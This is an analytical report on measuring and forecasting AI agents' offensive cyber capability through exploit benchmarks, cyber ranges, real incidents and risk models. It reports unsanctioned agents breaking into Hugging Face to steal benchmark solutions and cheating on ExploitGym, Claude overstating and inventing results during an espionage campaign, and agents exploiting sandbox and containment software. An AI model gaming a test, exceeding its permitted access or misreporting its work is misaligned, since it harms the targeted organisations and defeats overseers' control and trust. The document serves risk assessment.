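ExploitBench and ExploitGym both start from a flaw that someone else has found. OpenAI's security experts also tested whether Astra could attack current products without being given a flaw. They gave it the goal, the target's source code and builds, common research tools and access to the web. Astra could direct up to 64 additional agents. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they were not allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research.

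In the browser test, success meant running code outside the browser's sandbox. According to OpenAI, Astra found several unknown flaws and built a working exploit chain in 29 hours. The experts then found that the build they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the official stable release, which ordinary people use. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

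Restoring the missing protections therefore delayed Astra but did not stop it, whereas in ExploitGym, protections had defeated more than two-thirds of Mythos Preview's exploits. However, Astra began the second browser run with a chain that already worked on the weaker build, so the run was not a fresh test. The experts also helped in an important way, without breaking their own rules, by noticing that the first success was not against the real product. An attacker relying on the agent alone might have learned this only when the exploit failed.

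In the operating system test, Astra escalated its privileges to full control within 12 hours, against a configuration with extra protections. OpenAI's two accounts differ on the number of links. *Path to Astra* describes a chain that combined several flaws, while the system card describes an exploit that used one of the several flaws Astra had found.

Together, the two tests cover all three stages of a typical browser attack. They do not show that Astra could carry out the whole attack on one device, because OpenAI has withheld the product names and the two exploits may not work on the same system.

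The tests show that Astra can complete these links, but they provide little evidence of how often it would succeed. OpenAI describes "several" such assessments and gives results for two. Even if those two successes were the only attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 16% to 100%. OpenAI based its Critical rating of Astra's cyber capability partly on these results.

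Sandbox Bench, a smaller internal test, includes failures as well as successes. Its 22 challenges are based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to contain agents and process their files, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved 10 challenges and Sol solved one. Astra did best on runtimes, the programs that execute an agent's code, exploiting four of five. It also exploited five of the 14 programs that read files and one of the three that control network traffic.

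### FrontierCyber

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous cyber capabilities, has a larger collection of attacks on real systems. Its *FrontierCyber* describes challenges on phones, databases, browsers and other products. The testers plant no flaws and don't tell the model where to look. They set the model's starting access and its goal, such as reading a protected file, and hide a secret value that the model can obtain only by reaching that goal. Some challenges use older software with known flaws, so a success doesn't always involve a zero-day.

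Nobody knows the solutions in advance, so Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be from factors such as the strength of the protections, the amount of earlier security research and the likely length of the chain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the following success rates.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
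| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |

The predictions did not order the challenges well. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on the first three levels. A forecaster can't assume that a link that looks "medium" has a 30% success rate.

With only seven Elite challenges, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate as high as 41%, so the result does not show that agents cannot carry out such attacks. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one challenge, Astra ran its own code inside a browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had disabled the sandbox around web content. A complete attack would have required another exploit to escape the sandbox.

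OpenAI's browser test ended with that escape. Its result may differ from Irregular's because of the products tested or the resources available. OpenAI gave Astra web access and dozens of additional agents for 41 hours in total, whereas Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet.

FrontierCyber scores also go out of date because the challenges change in difficulty. Once a flaw becomes public, a challenge that required discovering it becomes an n-day task, and an update can make another challenge harder. Irregular therefore compares models only if they ran both on the same version of the test and at the same time.

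### What a score means in a chain model

To complete one link with an exploit, an attacker needs a usable flaw, an exploit for it, and a target on which the exploit works. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finding a flaw, a 40% chance of exploiting it, and an 80% chance that the exploit works on the intended target. The link then succeeds 16% of the time. ExploitBench and ExploitGym mainly measure the chance of exploiting a flaw, so a forecaster who used that 40% for the whole link would overestimate the attacker's chance of success.

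For an n-day, the attacker doesn't have to find the vulnerability, but the target must still be unpatched. Lee and Brumley also don't account for the work of turning a test exploit into something an attacker could use, or for whether it would still work when the target's exact version is uncertain. They warn against treating their scores as success rates for real attacks.

Other differences make the scores too low. An attacker can choose which flaw to exploit, while a benchmark assigns one. If an agent can exploit 39% of recent browser flaws and a target is exposed to five of them, the agent has about a 92% chance of exploiting at least one (1 − 0.61⁵), assuming independence. Benchmarks may also contain flaws that nobody could exploit, which an attacker would abandon for something easier.

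OpenAI tested Astra without the safeguards it applies to ordinary users, and the public version refuses to write exploits. GPT-5.5's default filters blocked every attempt when Wang and colleagues switched them on. The published rates therefore apply to an attacker who has stolen the model, defeated its safeguards or obtained a similar model without them.

Even a perfect score leaves uncertainty about the true success rate, and small differences in that rate compound over a long chain. With 41 successes out of 41, the true rate could still be as low as about 91%. The benchmark result is consistent with both a 91% rate, which would give a ten-link chain a 39% chance of success, and a 99.9% rate, which would give it a 99% chance.

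### Best attempt or average attempt

Suppose one agent always exploits half the flaws in a benchmark and never exploits the rest, while another has a 50% chance of exploiting any flaw on each attempt. Both succeed in half of their attempts. If the testers count a flaw as exploited when any of five attempts succeeds, the first agent still scores 50%, but the second scores 97%.

The best of many attempts is often the right measure for writing exploits, because attackers can try repeatedly on their own machines, where no defender sees the failures, and keep whatever works. The average, which shows what to expect from a single try, is more relevant to steps on the victim's network, where a failed try may raise an alarm.

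OpenAI reports both numbers for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The last column shows the calculated result for four attempts if each were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | One attempt | Best of four | Four independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |

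Three more attempts raised Sol's score by only 13 percentage points, whereas independent attempts would have raised it by 40. Sol kept failing most of the tasks it had failed once. Forecasters therefore can't calculate the best-of-many score from the average score, or the average from the best-of-many. They need testers to report both scores or the result of each attempt.

Switching to a different model doesn't make attempts independent either. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Both models exploited 91 of the same flaws, compared with about 21 if their successes had been unrelated. An attacker with both models could exploit 186 flaws, not the 256 that the OR formula predicts.

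A third rate is how often a finished exploit works when an attacker uses it. Suppose a chain has three links, each needing its own exploit, and each attempt to write one independently succeeds 40% of the time. With one attempt per link, the attacker gets a complete chain 6% of the time. With five private attempts per link, this rises to 78%. If each finished exploit then works on 80% of targets, independently of the others, the complete chain works on 51% of them, and the attacker can reuse it without redoing the development work.

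## How AI agents perform over whole attacks

An agent that can write every exploit in an attack may still fail to complete the attack. Evaluators therefore test agents on whole attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where attacks can be run safely. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had solved the hardest range of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), although nobody was defending it. There is much less evidence from real intrusions. Records show agents doing most of the work in a few attacks, but they seldom show how many other attempts failed.

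### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per run. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

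The testers planted the flaws that make up the attack route. AISI describes its ranges as sequential attack chains that begin after the attacker has gained network access, so a complete run does not include breaking in. The Last Ones range also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. This is a general problem with testing whole chains. When an agent fails at one step, testers can't see how well it would have done at the later ones.

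AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model from later in its development. The table gives the results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* alongside the April result. The last column is calculated from the counts.

| Range | Model | Complete runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
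| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The change from three completions to six could easily be luck. Two models with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved, because no model had completed that range before.

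In later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones, according to the news site The Decoder. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached about the level of Claude Opus 4.5. Open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on this range. This lag matters for forecasts because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer monitoring how it is used.

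### Comparing the results with the product rule

The April result gives forecasters a rare chance to compare a real chain with the product rule, under which the success rates of the steps multiply. If all 32 steps had the same success rate p, and a run ended at the first failure, three completions in ten would imply:

p = 0.3^(1 ÷ 32) ≈ 0.963

An agent with this success rate would complete an average of p + p² + … + p³² steps per run, or about 18, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so its seven failed runs averaged almost 18 steps. Under the product rule, failed runs would average only about 12.

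This suggests that failures clustered late in the attack, as do the results for Opus 4.6. Its average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3% per step. At that rate, Opus 4.6 should have completed about two runs in ten, but it completed none.

Ten runs are too few to be confident about this. Even if the product rule were right, chance would typically move a ten-run average by three or four steps, which is as large as the gap for Mythos Preview. An agent with Opus 4.6's implied success rate would finish none of ten runs about 9% of the time.

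If the pattern is real, the later steps may be harder, but the token limit could also produce it. AISI gave each run 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. A model that used most of its tokens on the first 20 steps would have few left for the last 12, and would seem to fail at steps it could have completed with a higher limit.

An agent on the range can retry a step without anyone stopping it, so the 96.3% is closer to the chance of getting past a step before the tokens run out than to the chance that a single try works. A forecaster who applied this figure to a defended network, where a failed try might end the attack, would overestimate the agent's chances.

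Multiplying success rates from separate tests can produce the opposite error. AISI also uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert level. Applying this rate to all 32 steps of The Last Ones would give a success rate of 0.73³², or 0.004%, for the whole chain, compared with the observed 30%. Most of the range's steps must be much easier than an expert challenge.

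Grouping the steps into milestones reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The Decoder describes a chart of the results in which the ninth and last milestone is full takeover of the network. If each of the nine milestones were as hard as an expert challenge, Mythos Preview would finish 6% of the time. To match the observed 30%, it would need to pass each milestone 87% of the time.

Neither calculation can show why a run failed. The model may have lacked a skill, or it may have had the skill but lost track of its plan. The Decoder notes that AISI's tests cannot distinguish between these causes. The difference matters for forecasting because better software around the model might quickly fix poor planning, without any improvement in the model.

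### Zero Energy

AISI built harder ranges after Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. The testers told the models only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

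AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers deliberately did not plant a route to the goal. The range was therefore not guaranteed to have a solution, and it has no official list of steps for scoring partial progress.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
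| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Sol could nearly complete The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy, which both Astra models solved every time. The product rule predicts an abrupt change like this when a model improves at every step of a long attack. A single obstacle that only the newer models could overcome would have the same effect. Zorz reports that the Astra models did their own security research during the runs and built tools as needed, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This makes the second explanation plausible, although both could be true.

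Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74% on this network. They provide much less information about other networks. Suppose an agent always succeeds against 60% of networks and always fails against the rest. Testers who picked one network at random and ran the agent on it twelve times would have a 60% chance of seeing twelve successes. To learn how often the agent succeeds across companies, they would need to run it on more networks rather than more times on the same one.

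### How the test conditions affected the results

A configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models more access than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the results measure the chance of completing the attack after its first stage. If that stage would have stopped half of the runs, the success rate for the intended attack would be 50% instead of 100%. The models might also have passed it every time. Nobody has published a run without the error, so the rate for the intended attack is unknown.

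Starting access made a large difference in another test. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes how the US consultancy Booz Allen ran 18 models in a live environment. When Claude Mythos started with a stolen employee login, it gained administrator control on every attempt, and three other models also took full control of the network. Without a login, only Mythos could break in from outside and take control.

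The Next Web also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th of the 18 models, but that this ranking no longer held when Booz Allen paired the model with attack software. A low score for a model tested alone is therefore weak evidence that attackers can't use it.

Several of Zero Energy's other conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a built-in Windows protection that didn't work well inside the simulation. The software had no security updates from September 2026 or later. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts.

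The lack of a response team probably matters most in runs that last many hours. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 5% chance each hour of noticing the attack and ending it. A 15.4-hour run would then escape detection 45% of the time, and a 42.6-hour run 11% of the time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect scores on an undefended range, but the faster model would succeed about four times as often against these defenders.

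The effect of the simulated company itself on the result is less clear. Zero Energy is small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten equipment that builds up in an old network. Real companies may be easier to attack because of that equipment and those users, or harder because they use cloud security tools that the range lacks. AISI also expects that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' performance. Forecasters therefore can't reduce the 100% by a standard amount to get a real-world rate. The NCSC still considered the result serious enough to tell organizations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

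The goal was also narrow, because a run ended when the model gained administrative control, partway through the last stage of the seven-stage kill chain. A real attacker would still have to find and remove the research data, or do whatever else the attack was for.

### Single skills and complete scenarios

Irregular tested the same two models on both short tasks and longer attacks, which makes it easier to see how much harder the longer attacks are. Its Atomic Challenges are 22 well-defined tasks that each test one kind of skill. CyScenarioBench has ten attack scenarios in which the agent must plan, adapt and recover from failures. The table gives average success rates.

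| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation (short tasks) | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation (short tasks) | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection (short tasks) | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete scenarios) | 27% | 59% |

Astra scored 6 and 15 percentage points higher than Sol on the first two kinds of task and almost the same on the third, yet its success rate on complete scenarios was more than double Sol's. Small improvements can produce a large difference when they compound across steps. In a hypothetical scenario with four steps of each of the first two kinds, Sol would succeed 0.94⁴ × 0.85⁴ = 41% of the time and Astra would always succeed.

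Astra's actual success rate on complete scenarios was only 59%, despite its perfect scores on the short tasks. Some scenarios may contain harder steps than any of the short tasks. Others may require the agent to avoid detection, its weakest skill in these tests, or to recover from a mistake that a short task would never expose. The published averages don't show which of these problems was most common.

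Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once and never solved the tenth. If Irregular ran each scenario equally often, Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts on those nine. That rate would matter more than the average over all ten to an attacker who could choose among similar targets. The average would overstate the risk to a defender whose network resembled the tenth scenario.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

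In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected one of the best-documented AI-run attacks. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

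The AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate, but people kept control of the main decisions. The table shows how the AI and the people divided the work.

| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Selected the organizations |
| Reconnaissance | Nearly all of the work, on several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Exploitation | Found weaknesses and prepared exploits | Approved the start of active exploitation |
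| Moving through the network | Collected and tested login details | Approved their use, especially on sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched, sorted and summarized it | Approved what to take |
| Record-keeping | All of the work | Probably passed access on to other teams |

These approvals took little time. In Anthropic's example of an exploitation sequence, the AI worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In its example of data collection, the AI worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. If both examples are typical, one person could supervise attacks on many organizations, and the size of a campaign would depend less on the number of skilled operators.

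The 80% to 90% figure measures how much of the work the AI did, not how often it succeeded. An attack in which AI does nine of ten steps still depends on the person who does the tenth. The operators also had to check Claude's claims, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work. Without these checks, an agent could base the rest of an attack on a success that never happened. Evaluators face the same problem, and Booz Allen scores models using network traffic and system logs rather than the models' own claims.

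Anthropic published rough numbers of both targets and successes for the campaign, which is unusual and makes it possible to estimate a chain success rate. If "a handful" means five, the attackers succeeded against about 17% of their targets. But Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them over ten days, which may have ended some intrusions that would have succeeded. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude. Because the 17% comes from one interrupted campaign, it would be a poor estimate of the next campaign's success rate.

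### Where attackers used AI

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK. The accounts used AI for all 14 tactics then in the catalog, but mostly for work that attackers do before they enter a network. For example, 69% used it to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% (54 accounts) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

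Four kinds of activity that mostly come late in an attack (gaining higher privileges, moving between machines, taking data out and causing damage) made up 8.7% of the observed actions. This doesn't show that the models were bad at these stages, because many account owners may never have gained access to a network or may have preferred to do the later work themselves. The study also ended just before Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones.

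Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score that combined the threat from the user, the help the model gave and the possible impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Improved detection may explain part of the rise, but users also asked for more help with work inside networks. The 54 accounts whose users moved between machines with the help of AI averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of this gap probably comes from how the score is calculated, since working inside a victim's network will tend to raise the impact score.

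The number of techniques was a poor guide to risk. The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to the group's software, which let the AI carry out one stage after another. An account might ask for help with 30 unrelated techniques and never complete an attack. A list of techniques therefore shows forecasters which steps attackers have tried to automate, but not whether they have chained them together.

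The sample also leaves out accounts with too little recorded detail to classify and attackers whom Anthropic never caught. Guru and colleagues didn't report how many of the 832 accounts succeeded in breaking into anything, so the data can't provide success rates for any stage.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the espionage campaign, this intrusion had no human operator. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent system that ran the whole attack over a weekend, from the first foothold to several internal groups of servers. When it published the disclosure, the company did not know which model was responsible.

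OpenAI later reported that the agents were its own. According to The Decoder, nobody had instructed them to break in, and they did it to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents in the wider incident at about 1,200 between July 7 and 13. This number covers more than the break-in, because many of the agents' efforts went into cheating on the benchmark ExploitGym in other ways. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, so the break-in did not require the model that later solved Zero Energy.

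The agents gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and to login details for several of its services. The company found no evidence that they had altered the public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean. At the time of the disclosure, it was still investigating whether the agents had reached any partner or customer data.

Hugging Face's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events. If each had been a required step with a 99.9% success rate, the attack would have had about a one in 24 million chance of success under the product rule. Most of the events must therefore have been searches, retries or work by other agents in parallel.

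Unlike the ranges, the target also had real defenders. Hugging Face detected the intrusion using AI and removed the attackers, but only after they had spread to several groups of servers. It then improved its alerts so that a serious warning would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The break-in shows that agents could carry a chain this far against a defended company, but one known success isn't enough to estimate how often they would.

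### The rise in attacks since September 2026

The most recent evidence is the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which describes a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use software originally built for authorized security testing, often with cheap downloadable models. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) writes that organizations in several sectors have had incidents and that one such program was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

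These attacks are less advanced than the best range results. The agents exploit weaknesses that defenders already know about, using tools that ordinary attackers already have. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, also describes the attacks as fast and large in scale, but the flaws as well understood and unsophisticated. According to the NCSC, the agents' advantages are speed, exhaustive search and low running costs. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency warns that future versions may be quieter.

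The NCSC describes automation mainly at the start of the intrusion chain, where agents try one weakness after another on internet-connected systems. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold that agents or people could use for the next stages. The agency's account does not give the number of attacks, the share that produced a foothold or the share of footholds that led to serious harm. The rise could therefore come from more attempts, a higher success rate or both.

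AISI's early ranges start roughly where many of these attacks stop, so a forecaster might try to multiply the success rates from the two. Suppose agents attack 1,000 organizations and get into 2% of them, and they complete 30% of attacks on a range that begins after entry. Multiplying these invented rates gives six complete attacks. But an organization that leaves an old flaw open to the internet probably has weak security inside its network too. If agents could complete 60% of attacks on the 20 organizations they entered, the total would be twelve. The forecaster needs the completion rate for networks that agents have managed to enter, which neither the ranges nor the NCSC's account measures.

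## How risk models turn step estimates into expected harm

A chain success rate measures how often an attack works, but a forecaster also needs to know how many attacks to expect and how much damage they do. Risk models combine these numbers into expected harm, the average damage per year if the estimates are right.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models at SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management. Each one uses the same formula:

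expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chain success rate × damage per success

AI could change any of the four factors. It might bring in new attackers, let existing ones attack more often, make each attempt more likely to work, or increase the damage.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how numerical risk estimates can be used in regulation and tested against events. An analyst could say, for example, that if an AI model scores above a certain level on a test, expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion with 90% confidence. A regulator can compare that claim with a legal limit. If a risk model predicts ten times more damage and the real total barely changes, the analysts know they have to revise the model.

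The SaferAI team chose its scenarios with four cybersecurity experts. They combined types of attacker, target and attack, then kept combinations that were realistic, historically common and likely to benefit from AI.

| Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing and altered invoices | Small and medium companies |
| One to three criminals | Data theft with purchased logins | Organizations with valuable data |
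| One to three criminals | Stealing logins to sell | Small and medium companies |
| Gang of about ten | Flooding online services with traffic | Banks and online businesses |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware | Small and medium companies |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware | Large companies |
| Leading state-level group | Power disruption | Regional utility |
| Leading state-level group | Power disruption | Large multi-state utility |
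| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage | Major defense contractor |

### One ransomware scenario in numbers

Murray and colleagues published the full calculation for ransomware attacks on small and medium companies. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for restoring them. In this scenario, the attackers get in through a software flaw and also steal data, which they threaten to publish.

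The calculation starts with a baseline in which AI gives attackers negligible help. To estimate the number of attackers, the researchers assumed that about 700 groups and individuals carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger criminal organizations, and that 200 of them are gangs of about ten people. They also assumed that 40% of these gangs attack companies of this size, 40% of those both encrypt and steal data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten. Other plausible assumptions gave from 1 to 40 gangs.

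There were three estimates of how many attacks each gang attempts a year. The gang's working capacity suggested 150. Past cases suggested about 35 successes a year, which would take 350 attempts if one in ten works. A gang that needs a ransom every month to stay motivated would have to make 400 attempts a year. The final estimate of 200 gives the most weight to working capacity.

The next table gives their estimates for the steps that can fail. The last row shows the product of each column. The middle product is from the paper, and the other two are calculated from its numbers.

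| Step | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running the attackers' code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Privilege escalation | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Moving between machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Controlling the attack remotely | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Taking the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
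| Encrypting files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Whole chain | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. The researchers assumed that 30% of victims pay a ransom averaging $550,000, which adds an average of $165,000 per attack. With the total rounded to $0.8 million, the expected harm is:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, Murray and colleagues compared the gangs' income with worldwide ransom payments. Their numbers imply about $20 million a year in ransoms for these ten gangs. If all ransomware attackers earned as much per person, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, not far from an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024.

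This check tests only the product, so it would miss errors that cancel. For example, doubling the number of attempts and halving the success rate would leave the total unchanged. The model may contain an error of this kind, because 200 attempts at 6.4% give each gang about 13 successes a year, while the past cases suggested 35. To estimate how much AI could improve the success rate, an analyst would need the number of attempts and the success rate to each be correct.

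### Why the model uses tactics instead of attack trees

The steps in the table are tactics from MITRE's ATT&CK catalog, which listed 14 when Murray and colleagues built the models. They included a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. For this scenario they left out three, including avoiding detection, whose effects they had already counted in other steps. They also gave two preparatory tactics a success rate of 100%, because a gang that fails to prepare never makes an attempt.

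The researchers rejected attack trees for three reasons. An attack tree describes a particular network, and no single network can represent every company in a scenario. Little data exists at that level of detail. Experts would also have to estimate far more numbers, including how the steps affect one another, and with so little data the model could easily overfit to a few cases. The researchers preferred ATT&CK to the kill chain because ATT&CK's larger set of tactics can describe both simple and complicated attacks.

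This choice makes the model smaller but each question harder to answer. An attacker may have to move between machines several times, and the expert must give one probability for all the moves together. If each of four moves succeeds 90% of the time, all four would succeed about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), close to the model's 65%. Later moves may be easier if the attacker learns a method on the first move and reuses it. Two experts could therefore disagree without realizing that one is picturing a single move and the other six.

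Where the researchers split a tactic into techniques, they used the AND and OR formulas from attack trees. They also used a third rule, CHOICE, for an attacker who can try only one of several methods. If two methods work 50% and 20% of the time, OR gives a 60% chance of success, while CHOICE gives at most 50%. CHOICE suits situations where a failed first try would alert the defenders.

### Estimating what AI adds

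No data directly connect an AI model's test scores to the success of real attacks, so Murray and colleagues relied on expert judgment. They used two benchmarks: Cybench, which contains 40 hacking-contest problems, and BountyBench, which contains real vulnerabilities from programs that pay researchers to report them. They ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate each factor if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

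Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to work on the small-company ransomware scenario. Each expert estimated ten factors at five difficulty levels, making 50 estimates per round. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. After the first round, skilled forecasters led a discussion of the disagreements, and the experts then estimated again.

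The experts differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' has reason to give a wide range, but the correlation between distance from the group average and width of the range was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, and another gave the same answer at all five difficulty levels.

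Because collecting human estimates for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five kinds of security expert, including a malware analyst and a network defender. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total harm than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

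The following table uses the simulated experts' most likely values for the five steps that the team asked experts about. The team did not ask about the other four because they already worked at least 85% of the time. The last row is a calculation that keeps those four steps at their baseline values.

| Step | No AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
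| Running the attackers' code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Whole chain | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |

Late-2025 AI improves no single step by more than 11 percentage points, but together the improvements raise the chain success rate by 63%. The second row is inconsistent, because an AI system that can solve more tasks should not make the attackers' code less likely to run. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty, while the simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell.

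### How much two benchmarks can show

The choice of benchmarks is one of the model's weakest points. Some experts said the tasks they were given had little to do with the attack step they had to estimate. For example, the team linked ransom negotiations to Cybench because its cryptography problems might indicate how well a gang could encrypt files. The researchers acknowledge that neither of their two benchmarks fits negotiation well.

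The scores also go out of date. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench. Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% in July 2026 and excluded Cybench from their list of indicators because it could no longer separate the best models. Once AI systems solve every task, the risk model would give the same estimate for an agent that just manages the hardest contest problem and one that can take over a hardened network.

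SaferAI's researchers accept that relying on two benchmarks is probably the approach's main limitation. They are working on adding cyber ranges, which would test the chain more directly, as well as records of what agents do during tests and reports of real incidents.

### What the nine models found

With late-2025 AI, expected harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest relative increase, because the simulated experts thought AI already helped attackers research their targets and write convincing messages. The team chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so seven of nine is not the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

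Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall may be a statistical artifact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

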